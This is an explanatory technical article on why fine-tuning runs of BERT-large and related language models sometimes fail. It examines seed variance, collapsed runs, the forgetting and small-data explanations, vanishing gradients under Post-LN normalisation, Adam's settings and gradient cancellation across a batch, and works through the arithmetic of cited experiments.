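# Why fine-tuning runs of language models fail: vanishing gradients, Adam's bias correction, mixout and other remedies

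## What is a failed fine-tuning run?

Fine-tuning is a second round of training for a neural network. In the first round, called pretraining, the network learns from a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of examples for one task, such as classifying film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. A few thousand labelled examples are often enough because the network has already learned a lot about language.

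Sometimes fine-tuning fails outright. The same model, dataset and settings can produce a good classifier on one attempt and a useless one on the next. The only difference may be the random seed, the number that fixes a run's chance elements, mainly the starting weights of any new layer and the order of the training data. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) noted in passing in *BERT*, the paper that introduced Google's language model of that name, that fine-tuning the larger version was "sometimes unstable on small datasets", so they restarted it several times and kept the best result. Much of the research on failed runs dates from 2018 to 2022 and concerns BERT and closely related models. Far larger models have since replaced them, but researchers still use the same vocabulary, with some of the same confusion.

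### How a pretrained model becomes a classifier

BERT is a transformer, a stack of layers. It takes in text as a sequence of word pieces, with one vector (a list of numbers) for each piece. Every layer mixes information between the vectors and passes the revised vectors to the next layer. BERT-large, the version with the failed runs, has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes. Its developers pretrained it mainly by hiding 15% of the word pieces in books and Wikipedia articles and having the model fill them in. They also put a special marker at the start of every input, and the top layer's vector for this marker serves as a summary of the whole input.

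To make a classifier, one replaces the old output layer, which predicted the missing words, with a new one that has a row of weights for each class. Two classes need 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 new weights, or 0.0006% of the model (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020, *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*). The new weights start as small random numbers, while the rest start from their pretrained values. Full fine-tuning, the usual practice with BERT, then updates all the weights.

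The new layer turns the summary vector into one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes scored a and b, the first gets probability e^a / (e^a + e^b), so equal scores give each class a probability of one half. Training tries to lower the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. The loss is close to 0 when the model confidently picks the correct class and large when it confidently picks the wrong one.

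The gradient is, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Backpropagation computes it layer by layer, from the top of the model to the bottom. At the output, the signal for each class is the model's probability minus the right answer, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for any other (Bui and Wang, 2026, *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications*). Each layer below multiplies the signal it receives from above by its own local rate of change. In BERT-large, the signal passes through more than twenty layers on its way to the bottom, and if many of the factors are small, almost nothing remains of it. In this condition, called vanishing gradients, some layers stop learning.

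Each training step averages the gradients from a batch of examples and updates the weights once, with the learning rate scaling the size of the update. An epoch is one pass through the training data. *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) gives a typical recipe: batches of 16, three epochs, and a learning rate that rises linearly from zero to 0.00002 over the first tenth of the steps, called the warm-up, then falls back to zero. For a dataset of 2,491 examples, this means 156 steps per epoch and 468 in total, with a warm-up of about 47. The run is so short that a model that stalls at the beginning has little time to recover.

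Nearly all of this work uses a form of Adam to turn gradients into weight changes. Kingma and Ba introduced it in *Adam* (2014), and *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still lists it among the most commonly used optimisers. For every weight, Adam keeps two running averages, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by the learning rate. If the gradients for a weight keep the same sign and similar size, the ratio is close to one and the weight moves by about the learning rate. If they flip sign from batch to batch, the first average shrinks but the second does not, so the weight hardly moves. The overall scale of the gradients cancels out, so gradients a hundred times larger would produce practically the same step. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first. Adam includes a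 bias correction for this, but BERTAdam, the version released with BERT, leaves it out.

### Three small tasks and their baselines

Most experiments on failed runs use a few tasks from GLUE (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a set of nine English language-understanding tests. The three that recur, RTE, MRPC and CoLA, have small datasets. In RTE, the model must decide whether one sentence entails a second. In MRPC, it must decide whether two sentences from online news mean the same thing. In CoLA, it must judge whether single sentences from books and articles on linguistics are grammatical.

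| Task | Training examples | Score | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,491 | accuracy | 0.53 |
| MRPC | 3,669 | mean of accuracy and F1 | 0.75 |
| CoLA | 8,551 | Matthews correlation | 0 |

By the standard definition, a fine-tuning run has failed if its final accuracy is no higher than the majority baseline, which is the accuracy one gets by always predicting the most common class. Mosbach and colleagues use this definition, following Dodge and colleagues.

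The baseline depends on the metric as well as the data, which causes mistakes. In MRPC, 68% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a model that answers "yes" to everything has an accuracy of 0.68. Its precision (the share of its "yes" answers that are right) is also 0.68, and its recall (the share of true paraphrases that it finds) is 1. F1 combines precision and recall, and here it is 2 × 0.68 / 1.68, or about 0.81. The 0.75 in the table is the mean of accuracy and F1. Mosbach and colleagues print the same 0.75 next to F1 alone, where it is too low. It makes an F1 of 0.81 look better than the baseline, although a model can get that score by answering "yes" to every pair.

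CoLA shows the opposite effect. Its metric, the Matthews correlation, measures the agreement between predicted and true labels on a scale from −1 to 1, and uninformed guessing scores 0. A model that labels every sentence grammatical also scores 0, but its plain accuracy would be 69%, because 69% of the sentences in the development set (the labelled examples held back for checking) are grammatical.

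### One failed run, followed through

Suppose that somebody fine-tunes BERT-large on RTE with the recipe above and draws a bad seed. At the start the new output layer holds small random weights, so the two class scores for any pair of sentences lie close together and softmax gives each class a probability of about one half. The loss on one example is then

−ln(1/2) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

It makes no difference which label is correct, since both have the same probability. Sixteen such examples average to 0.693 as well.

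In a successful run the training loss falls. It is 0.105 when the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 0.010 when the probability is 0.99. In the failed run the loss stays close to its initial value. Mosbach and colleagues found the same pattern throughout training in all ten failed RTE runs they plotted, with accuracy on the development set at the level of the majority classifier.

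The accuracy can be exactly 53%, rather than the 50% expected from random guessing, because the model outputs whichever label has the higher probability, even if the difference is small. Suppose it gives the more common class a probability of 0.51 for every pair. It then labels every pair with that class and is right 53% of the time. Its average loss is 0.53 × 0.673 + 0.47 × 0.713 ≈ 0.692, which is indistinguishable from ln 2 on a plot.

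This pattern rules out overfitting, the usual explanation when a large model trained on a small dataset does badly. An overfitted model has a training loss near zero but does badly on new examples, whereas the failed run has not learned even its training examples. There is still error to correct. With both probabilities at one half, the error signal at the output is plus or minus 0.5 for every example. Whatever stops the learning therefore acts on that signal after it leaves the output.

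The figure of 0.693 applies to tasks with two classes of roughly equal size. With three equal classes, the corresponding value is ln 3, about 1.099. When the classes are unequal, a model can lower its loss slightly without using the input, by giving each class a probability equal to its share of the data. This brings the loss to about 0.63 on MRPC, where the split is 68 to 32, and to about 0.62 on CoLA, where it is 69 to 31. If the loss on CoLA falls from 0.69 to 0.62 and then stays flat, the model may have learned only that most sentences are grammatical.

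### Collapse, degeneracy and divergence

Bui and Wang distinguish two forms of failed run. In a collapsed state, the model gives the same label to every input. In a degenerate solution, the labels vary but carry little or no information about the task.

A collapsed run predicts the same class for every example, so its accuracy equals that class's share of the data, and collapsed runs tend to have identical scores. When Bui and Wang fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, with an alternative loss function called focal loss, all ten seeds scored 68.38% on MRPC and 69.13% on CoLA. The seed variance, meaning the spread of final scores across runs that differ only in their seed, was zero. A low spread is therefore uninformative until the scores are compared with the baseline. Bui and Wang also examined a collapsed run of RoBERTa-large, a close relative of BERT, on a task that asks for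 the more plausible of two causes or effects. The summary vectors of ten different examples had become nearly identical, so the output layer had almost no information to distinguish them.

Degenerate solutions are harder to count. The RTE development set has only 278 examples, so a model that labels them by coin flip would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. Roughly one such model in six would score above the 53% baseline and not count as a failed run. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) allow some margin for this in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, where they describe RTE runs below 55% as close to random guessing.

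Earlier papers do not make Bui and Wang's distinction. Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, use "degenerate" for any outlier close to random guessing, and Zhang and colleagues use it for any run that fails to beat the random baseline. Lee, Cho and Kang (2019), in *Mixout*, describe unusable models with chance-level accuracy. All three descriptions cover collapsed states too. Counting the predicted labels would separate the two forms in seconds, but a published accuracy figure usually does not.

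Divergence is a different event, in which the training loss rises and does not come back down. Kingma and Ba use the word in this sense, for what often happens when an optimiser takes steps that are far too large. For pretraining, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, count a run as diverged once its loss has been more than 0.5 nats per token above its lowest value so far for at least 600 consecutive steps. (A nat is the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms, so a loss of ln 2 is 0.693 nats.) They show four runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on data with 15% random noise, identical except for the seed. Two of the runs diverged. A third had spikes in its loss but recovered quickly, and they class it and the fourth as stable.

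The failed RTE run does not count as diverged by that test. Its loss never climbs, and at 468 steps the run is too short to meet the criterion even if it did. Yet Dodge and colleagues say that BERT runs "diverge" when they finish near the majority baseline. Lee and colleagues use the word for weights that move away from their pretrained values, which need not do any harm. Bui and Wang use it in their theoretical analysis for the expected gap in loss between two models trained from different seeds. A statement that a third of the runs diverged can therefore refer to a loss curve, a final score or a distance, and the reader has to check which one its author meant.

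The last case is a run that works but scores worse than comparable runs. Papers sometimes call this a failure too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned for reasoning in Greek with LoRA, a method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices. The runs differed only in their random seed. Two scored near 76, and the third "collapses" to 68.7. That is a serious loss, concentrated in logic and instruction-following, but the weakest model still reasoned in Greek throughout and at about the same length as the others, unlike a collapsed classifier, which repeats a single answer. The paper interprets the result as an occasional failure mode rather than ordinary variation between seeds. Three runs are too few to decide that, because the paper's 95% interval for the standard deviation between seeds runs from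 2.3 to 27.7 points.

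## How common are failed runs, and are small datasets or forgetting to blame?

The first report of failed runs dates from 2018, when Devlin and colleagues introduced BERT, but it included no numbers. For the small GLUE tasks, they gave only the score of the best restart, so the failures don't appear in their results.

A month later, Phang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large 20 times on each small task and plotted every score. Some runs scored close to random guessing, far below the rest. They also reported the best score of the 20, and for their entries on GLUE's public leaderboard they picked from 100 runs per small task.

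### Counting the failures

Failure rates vary widely with the model, the task and the training recipe. BERT-base, the smaller version with 110 million weights, does not have the problem, as Mosbach and colleagues confirmed in their own runs. With BERT-large, up to about half the runs fail.

Fine-tuning runs of newer models fail too. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained nine models, from BERT-base to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B, to detect made-up answers. They trained each model 59 times at each of four training-set sizes, for 2,124 runs in total. With RoBERTa-large and 2,000 examples, most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five missed the required score, and several of those were near chance. The seed also determined which examples each run was trained on, so it had more influence than in the BERT studies.

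| Source | Model and task | Runs | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phang and colleagues | BERT-large, film reviews (SST), cut to 5,000 examples | 20 | 5 |
| Lee and colleagues | BERT-large, CoLA | 20 | 7 |
| Lee and colleagues | BERT-large, sentence similarity (STS-B) | 20 | 2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | BERT-large, RTE | 50 | 48% (accuracy below 55%) |
| Choi and colleagues | RoBERTa-large, made-up answers, 2,000 examples | 59 | about 1 in 5 (below the required score) |

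These rates are rough. With seven failures in 20 runs, the 95% interval for the true rate is 15% to 59%. All the BERT-large rows also come from runs with BERTAdam, which lacks bias correction, and according to Zhang and colleagues this makes failures more frequent.

Even nominally identical recipes give different results. On RTE, Lee and colleagues got a mean accuracy of 56.5% over 20 runs with batches of 32, while Mosbach and colleagues got 50.9% over 25 runs with batches of 16. The second mean is below the majority baseline of 53%. This suggests that many runs failed and that some of them predicted only the less common label, which is right just 47% of the time.

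*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) reports that four of ten training runs collapsed, including two with an 8-billion-parameter model. The runs used different models and training methods, so this count does not give the failure rate for any one model or method.

### A grid of 2,100 runs

Usually one seed sets both the starting weights and the data order, so you can't tell from a bad run which one caused it. Dodge and colleagues used 25 seeds for the output layer's starting weights and another 25 for the data order, and fine-tuned BERT-large once with every pairing, for 625 runs each on RTE, MRPC and CoLA. On SST, which has 67,000 training examples, they used 15 seeds of each kind, for 225 runs. They kept the pretrained weights and all other settings the same throughout.

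For each seed, they calculated the standard deviation of the scores across the runs that shared it, then averaged the results. When runs share their starting weights, for example, the remaining spread comes from the data order.

| Standard deviation of scores | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same starting weights, different data orders | 0.058 | 0.066 | 0.090 | 0.0028 |
| Same data order, different starting weights | 0.059 | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.0024 |
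| Both different | 0.061 | 0.069 | 0.101 | 0.0028 |

Dodge and colleagues conclude that the two factors contribute about equally. The table also shows that holding one of them constant barely reduces the variation. If the two acted independently, their variances would add, and the total standard deviation on MRPC would be √(0.058² + 0.059²) ≈ 0.083. It is actually 0.061, barely more than when only one factor varies. Most of the variation must therefore come from how the starting weights and data order are paired, and weights that work well with one order can fail with another. However, each pairing ran only once, so this effect can't be separated from other randomness in training, such as dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the model's units at each step.

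All four tasks have two classes, and the result may not extend to tasks with more. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024) measured the importance of data order and starting weights while allowing for interactions between them. A positive score marks a factor as important. In fine-tuning on two-class datasets, data order scored 0.25 and starting weights scored 0.19. With more classes, the score for data order fell to −0.14, and the score for starting weights fell to −0.30 for BERT and 0.04 for RoBERTa.

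#### Two peaks

A standard deviation is a poor summary of these scores because their distribution can have two peaks. On MRPC and RTE, Dodge and colleagues found one peak for working models and another near the majority baseline. With the worst seeds, a run was more likely to fail than to succeed.

Suppose that a share q of the runs ends at a low score a and the rest at a high score b. Ignoring the small spread within each group, the standard deviation is

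(b − a) × √(q(1 − q)).

If one RTE run in five fails at 53% and the others reach 70%, the standard deviation is 17 × 0.4 = 6.8 points, close to the 6.9 in the table. But it is the same if four runs in five fail, so the standard deviation alone is not enough to determine the failure rate.

We can sometimes infer how many runs failed from the mean and standard deviation together. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On one version of RTE, the mean accuracy was 69.6% and the standard deviation was 18.2 points. Two runs at 47.3% and three at 84.5% would produce these figures. A model that always gives the less common label scores 47.3%, and 84.5% is close to the 84.0% that the same model averaged on another version of the task. Two of the five runs therefore probably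 collapsed, and there may have been no run that scored near 69.6%.

#### Lucky seeds

Dodge and colleagues also tested whether some seeds are better than others. For each task, they compared the best starting weights with the worst, and the best data order with the worst, and found a significant difference (p < 0.05) in all eight cases. This test is too lenient because 25 seeds form 300 possible pairs, and the most extreme pair will often look significant even if all the seeds are equally good. After a standard correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of pairs, only two of the eight differences remain significant, those for starting weights on MRPC and data order on SST.

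Comparing seeds across tasks gives better evidence on whether starting weights matter. All four tasks have two classes, so the same starting weights can be used for each. The weights from seed 12 had the best average score on RTE and CoLA, the second best on MRPC and the third best on SST. If starting weights made no difference, the chance of any seed doing this well on all four would be less than 1 in 200. Zhou and colleagues found no seed that was best across their 13 tasks, but they tried only five seeds and used a different model.

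The new layer holds only 0.0006% of the model's weights, but its starting weights matter because every gradient has to pass through it to reach the rest of the model. At the start, the error signal is +0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other. If the layer's two rows of weights are w₁ and w₂, the signal that reaches the summary vector is therefore 0.5 × (w₁ − w₂) or its negative, depending on the label. Every example pushes the summary vector along the same random line, in one direction or the other, so the new layer's starting weights determine the direction of the first updates throughout the model. Dodge and colleagues left open why some directions work better than others.

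Picking the best run from so many raises the reported score. The best RTE run in the grid reached 77.3%, compared with about 70% in earlier papers that used the same model and tried fewer seeds. Some of that gain does not reflect a better model. Zhang and colleagues simulated the selection by drawing repeatedly from 50 runs per task. With too many candidates, the chosen model's score on separate test data began to fall because the selection favoured models that happened to suit the validation examples. They recommend five or ten runs. Dodge and colleagues suggested stopping unpromising runs early to save computing time.

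### The forgetting explanation

One early explanation for failed runs was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses its ability to do one task when it trains on another. Fine-tuning would, on this explanation, overwrite the knowledge of language that BERT gained in pretraining. Phang and colleagues mentioned the danger in 2018. Lee and colleagues then designed mixout, which keeps the weights close to their pretrained values, partly to prevent forgetting. Mixout reduced the number of failed runs, which seemed to support the explanation. However, Lee and colleagues measured forgetting only in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With BERT they only counted failures, and mixout could have reduced those for some other reason.

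To measure forgetting directly, Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on RTE and selected three failed and three successful models. They tested how well each could still fill in hidden words in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text that BERT had seen in pretraining. They measured this by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per hidden word. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. They then restored the pretrained weights one layer at a time, starting at the top, and measured perplexity again after each layer until all 24 were restored.

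The failed models had become worse at predicting words. Restoring the original weights of about the top ten of the 24 layers was often enough to recover this ability, so the damage was in the upper part of the network. The successful models showed the same pattern, but their perplexity rose much less, so forgetting is associated with failure.

Mosbach and colleagues argue that failure causes the forgetting, not the reverse. Catastrophic forgetting normally happens because a network learns a new task at the expense of an old one, but the flat training loss shows that these networks had not learned the new one. The damage is concentrated in the top layers, which fits their account. In a failed run, those layers still receive large gradients while most others receive hardly any, so they keep changing even though the model makes no progress.

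This test cannot establish the order of events, because it measures perplexity only after training has finished. It also covers only six models and one task. The same result could arise if a few oversized updates damaged the top layers in the first steps and this damage, which is not quite "forgetting", then caused the failure to learn. Measuring perplexity every few steps from the start of a run would distinguish the two possibilities.

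Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence against the forgetting explanation. Before fine-tuning BERT-large, they replaced the weights of up to six top layers, and of the small layer that prepares the summary vector, with random numbers. If runs failed because the top layers lost their pretrained knowledge, this should have made the results worse. Instead, mean scores rose on every dataset, and the spread between seeds usually shrank. On RTE, the mean rose from 69.5% to 72.6%. The largest gain was on 1,000 examples from MNLI, a three-class version of the entailment task, where the mean rose from 52.2% to 66.4% and the standard deviation fell from 4.2 points to 0.6.

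The pretrained knowledge in the top layers is therefore unnecessary, at least on these tasks. Replacing more layers eventually stopped helping and could lower the score, presumably because the lower layers hold more general knowledge of language. Bad updates may still damage the top layers in a way this experiment does not rule out, since the distorted weights may be harder to train than fresh random ones. Zhang and colleagues also used Adam with bias correction, which had already made failures much rarer.

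### The small-data explanation

Most early papers attributed failed runs to small datasets, and the evidence seemed to support this. BERT-large had failed runs on RTE, MRPC and CoLA, each with fewer than 10,000 training examples. On SST, which has 67,000, the standard deviation across the grid's 225 runs was only 0.0028, too small for even one to have failed. When Phang and colleagues cut SST to 5,000 examples, five of 20 runs failed.

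But cutting a dataset also shortens the training. The number of steps is

epochs × training examples ÷ batch size,

and nearly everyone followed the advice of Devlin and colleagues to train for three epochs, whatever the size of the dataset. With the batches of 24 that Phang and colleagues used, three epochs on the full SST data take about 8,400 steps. On 5,000 examples they take 625. Phang and colleagues suspected that this was a handicap, and wrote that they expected better results on the reduced datasets from more careful tuning of the training time and learning rate.

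Mosbach and colleagues separated the two effects by fine-tuning BERT-large on 1,000 examples each from MRPC, CoLA and QNLI, a task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They used 25 seeds for each reduced dataset, training first for three epochs and then for as many steps as three epochs on the full dataset. At their batch size of 16, the step counts are as follows:

| Task | Full training set | Steps for three epochs, full set | Steps for three epochs, 1,000 examples | Epochs on 1,000 examples to match the full set |
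|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 3,669 | 690 | 189 | about 11 |
| CoLA | 8,551 | 1,605 | 189 | about 26 |
| QNLI | 104,744 | 19,641 | 189 | about 310 |

With 1,000 examples and three epochs, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. When training on the 1,000 examples ran for as many steps as on the full datasets, no run failed on MRPC or QNLI and only one failed on CoLA, about the same as with all the data. Having less data therefore lowered the models' scores but did not make the runs fail.

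Mosbach and colleagues repeated the experiment on SciTail, an entailment task built from science questions, and gave exact figures.

| SciTail, 25 seeds | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set, 3 epochs | 95.1 | 0.4 | 96.0 |
| 1,000 examples, 3 epochs | 69.8 | 17.9 | 89.4 |
| 1,000 examples, 71 epochs | 87.5 | 0.9 | 89.1 |

The best run on 1,000 examples scored practically the same after three epochs as after 71. A run with a lucky seed could reach that score in fewer than 200 steps, so the extra training mainly helped runs with unlucky seeds.

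Zhang and colleagues independently found a similar result. They cut eight GLUE datasets to 1,000 examples each. Three epochs would take 96 steps at their batch size of 32, but they tried training for 200 to 3,200 steps instead. On MNLI, where the difference was largest, longer training raised the mean accuracy from 52.2% to 67.5% and reduced the standard deviation from 4.2 points to 1.1. They used bias correction in both cases, so extra steps can help even with bias correction.

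These experiments show that BERT-large can train reliably on 1,000 examples, but not why extra steps help. The warm-up takes up the first tenth of the run, so when the run on QNLI grows from 189 to 19,641 steps, the warm-up grows from about 19 steps to nearly 2,000. The learning rate therefore rises much more gradually in the longer run, which also has more time to recover from a bad start. Mosbach and colleagues note that changing the number of steps changes the learning-rate schedule. To separate the two effects, one could give the long run a 19-step warm-up. One could also train BERT-large on all 104,744 QNLI examples for only 189 steps. If the number of steps is what matters, it should fail just as often as it does with 1,000 examples and 189 steps.

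With 25 seeds, the experiments could also miss occasional failures. A set-up that fails 11% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 25 runs without a failure. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% with similar confidence would take 59 runs without a failure.

A large dataset does not guarantee success either, at least with RoBERTa-large. Across 13 tasks, Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.25 between training set size and the spread between seeds, and 13 tasks are too few to distinguish that from zero. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task they describe as relatively large, the standard deviation between seeds was 12.2 points. Bui and Wang, using ten seeds, got 14.5 points on MultiRC and 15.4 on RTE.

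## Why do gradients vanish in a failed run?

In a failed run the error signal at the output is at full strength, yet most of the network learns nothing from it. To find where the signal gets lost, Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on RTE and recorded the gradient norms of different layers throughout one failed run and one successful run. (The norm is the square root of the sum of squared gradients over all the weights in a matrix, so it measures their overall size.)

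In the failed run, only the two layers at the top of the network, the output layer and the small layer that prepares the summary vector, kept sizeable gradients to the end. Gradients in the bottom layers were close to zero. The successful run began in much the same way, but its gradients grew after about step 70, and by the end they were nearly 100 times as large as in the failed run. A working model makes smaller errors, so its signal at the output is weaker. To produce larger gradients, a far larger share of that signal must reach the lower layers.

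Small gradients in the bottom layers thus seem normal when fine-tuning of BERT-large begins. By step 70 of a 468-step run, the warm-up has been over for more than 20 steps. The failed run differs in that its gradients there stay small. This evidence comes from one pair of runs, but Mosbach and colleagues saw the same pattern in a pair for RoBERTa and another for ALBERT, a BERT variant that uses the same weights in every layer.

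Vanishing gradients are an old problem in deep networks, usually addressed by careful initialisation. If a layer has 1,024 inputs of variance 1, and its random weights have variance 1/1,024, its outputs also have variance 1 on average, so signals keep their size from layer to layer. But fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, and redrawing or rescaling them would destroy what the model learned in pretraining. One can redraw at most a few of the top layers. Zhang and colleagues redrew up to six.

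### Layer normalisation and depth

Part of the explanation may lie in BERT's design. Each transformer layer has two sub-layers: attention, which mixes information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. A sub-layer computes a correction F(x) and adds it to its input x. Layer normalisation (LN) then rescales the vector so that its entries have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, before applying a learned scale. BERT normalises after the addition, an arrangement called Post-LN. The main alternative, Pre-LN, normalises only the input to F:

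Post-LN: output = LN(x + F(x))

Pre-LN: output = x + F(LN(x))

Normalisation divides a vector by its standard deviation, and in the backward pass it divides the gradient by the same number. Chen and Wei (2026) calculate the effect in a deep stack in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*. If a sub-layer's input x and output F(x) are independent and each has standard deviation 1, their sum has standard deviation √2, so every sub-layer shrinks the gradient on the direct path by a factor of √2. After L sub-layers, a fraction 2^(−L/2) of the gradient remains. That is about 0.00000006 for the 48 sub-layers of BERT-large and 0.0002 for the 24 of BERT-base, which would fit with only the larger model having failed runs.

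However, the calculation follows only the direct path from the sum back to x. The gradient also returns through F, which can offset the reduction. In the idealised case, normalisation halves the squared gradient, but combining the two paths doubles it again. In *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) prove that gradients do not shrink towards the bottom of a Post-LN encoder with random starting weights, given some independence and symmetry assumptions. In their 18-layer translation models, gradients vanished only in the Post-LN decoders, which generate the translation. *B2T Connection* (2022) also places the exponential decay in the decoder, whereas BERT is an encoder.

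*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) had earlier shown gradients shrinking towards the lower layers with Post-LN and staying about even with Pre-LN. But the models in that study had decoders as well as encoders. The researchers also averaged each weight's gradient over many batches before computing the norm, so gradients with opposite signs could cancel.

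These results all describe models with random starting weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights. *Mix-LN* (2024) is more relevant here. It reports that the standard deviation before normalisation gradually grows above 1 as a Post-LN model trains, and that the resulting reductions in the gradient multiply across layers. If the standard deviation averaged 1.2 over 48 sub-layers, the gradient on the direct path would shrink about 6,300-fold. This might explain why even a successful run of BERT-large starts with small gradients in the bottom layers, although none of these papers reports measuring the standard deviation in BERT-large.

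In Pre-LN models, x bypasses the normalisation, so the gradient always has a path to the bottom of the network along which it doesn't shrink. Chen and Wei describe Pre-LN as the default in modern large language models. But *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that the vectors can grow exponentially from layer to layer and make gradients explode, and *Mix-LN* reports that the deeper layers contribute little. *Peri-LN* (2025) examines a compromise that normalises both the input and the output of F. Chen and Wei instead keep Post-LN, multiply x by the number of sub-layers before adding F, and add an extra normalisation inside F. By their formula, a model with 48 sub-layers would preserve about 99% of the gradient on the direct path, and they trained models with more than 1,000 sub-layers this way.

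If Post-LN causes failed runs, Pre-LN models should have fewer of them. Xiong and colleagues pretrained a Pre-LN version of BERT-base and found that it learned MRPC and RTE faster than the original, but BERT-base does not have the problem of failed runs. Bui and Wang used ordinary fine-tuning on six tasks and found that the standard deviation between seeds averaged 11.1 points for RoBERTa-large, which is Post-LN, and 2.4 for Llama-3.2-1B, which is Pre-LN. The two models differ in too many other ways to attribute this gap to the placement of normalisation. Pre-LN models can also fail, since every run of the same Llama model collapsed on three of the six tasks when Bui and Wang trained it with focal loss. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune two 24-layer BERTs that differ only in the placement of normalisation and count the failed runs.

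### A barrier between the two outcomes

Mosbach and colleagues also mapped the loss around failed and successful models. Three sets of weights define a plane: the pretrained weights θp, the weights of a failed model θf and those of a successful one θs. Every point on it has the form

θp + α(θf − θp) + β(θs − θp),

which puts the pretrained model at (0, 0), the failed one at (1, 0) and the successful one at (0, 1). They let α and β run from −1.5 to 1.5 in 40 steps each and computed the loss at all 1,600 points, using 128 training examples and no dropout.

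The failed model lay in a valley where the loss was high and the gradients were small. A ridge of higher loss separated it from the valley of the successful model. The maps for RTE, MRPC and CoLA looked very similar.

This helps explain why a failed run does not recover. Small gradients give it little direction, and the learning rate falls steadily after the warm-up, so late steps are too short to move it far. But the plane covers only two of 340 million dimensions, so a ridge that crosses the whole plane may have a way around it in other dimensions. The maps also cannot show how the run got into the bad valley, because they include only its start and end points.

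### Cause or symptom?

It is hard to blame small gradients for the failure, because the size of Adam's updates hardly depends on the overall scale of the gradients. Liu and colleagues found that the updates in a translation model were consistent in size even though the gradients were not.

Small gradients can still stall Adam because it adds a small constant to the denominator of its update to avoid dividing by zero. Mosbach and colleagues set this constant to 0.000001 for BERT. In a matrix of 1,024 × 1,024 weights, a gradient norm of 0.001 means a typical gradient of 0.000001 per weight, so the constant halves the step. With a norm of 0.00001, the step is only 1% of its normal length. Whether small gradients stall Adam therefore depends on their absolute size as well as the ratio between the two runs.

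Adam's running average of squared gradients can have the same effect. It keeps 99.9% of its value at each step, so it covers roughly the last 1,000 steps, which is longer than the whole RTE run. Suppose a layer has large gradients for ten steps, and they then drop to a hundredth of their size. A hundred steps later, BERTAdam still moves the weights by only about a tenth of the learning rate, because the earlier large gradients still dominate the average.

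So vanishing gradients could keep a run from recovering without being the original cause of its failure. Liu and colleagues tried to separate these two roles by changing the gradients and checking whether training improved. All the models they compared had 18 encoder and 18 decoder layers and were trained to translate English into German.

| Model | Vanishing gradients | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Post-LN encoder and decoder | yes | diverged |
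| Post-LN encoder, Pre-LN decoder | no | diverged |
| Pre-LN encoder and decoder | no | converged |
| Post-LN with Admin | yes | converged |

The second model still failed to train after its vanishing gradients were removed, and the fourth trained well despite having them. Admin, the method in the last row, gives x a larger weight at the start of training, so each sub-layer's output depends less on F. It scored higher on translation than Pre-LN, 29.0 against 28.4.

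Liu and colleagues attribute the instability to amplification. When a layer's output depends heavily on F, a small change to the weights causes a large change in the output, and these changes add up across layers. In their analysis, the total change grows in proportion to the number of layers with Post-LN, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number with Pre-LN. Going from the 12 layers of BERT-base to the 24 of BERT-large would double the total change with Post-LN and raise it by just over a quarter with Pre-LN. This explanation, in which large updates cause the instability, also fits the contrast between the two models.

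The experiment is limited evidence about BERT because its models were trained from scratch and failed by diverging, whereas the loss in a failed RTE run stays flat. Still, it shows that vanishing gradients and failure don't always occur together. The successful RTE run shows this too, since it had small gradients for 70 steps and recovered. Mosbach and colleagues write of "optimization difficulties that lead to vanishing gradients", which implies that the vanishing gradients result from an earlier problem.

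### Gradients that cancel

Bui and Wang propose a different account, in which individual examples have substantial gradients but these cancel when training averages them over a batch.

Take a batch of 16 inputs, eight from each class. Suppose that the model has come to represent all of them by the same summary vector h, and gives each class a probability of one half. For the output weights of the first class, the gradient from one example is (p − y)h, where p is the probability of that class and y is 1 if the example belongs to it and 0 otherwise. The eight examples of the first class contribute −½h each, and the eight of the second class contribute +½h each:

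8 × (−½h) + 8 × (½h) = 0.

Every example has a gradient, but the sum is zero and the weights do not move. The same is true in every layer where the 16 inputs have identical representations, since each signal there passes through the same rates of change. Further down, where the inputs still differ, the cancellation need not be exact. (Training on rewards can reach a similar standstill, when all the sampled answers earn the same reward.)

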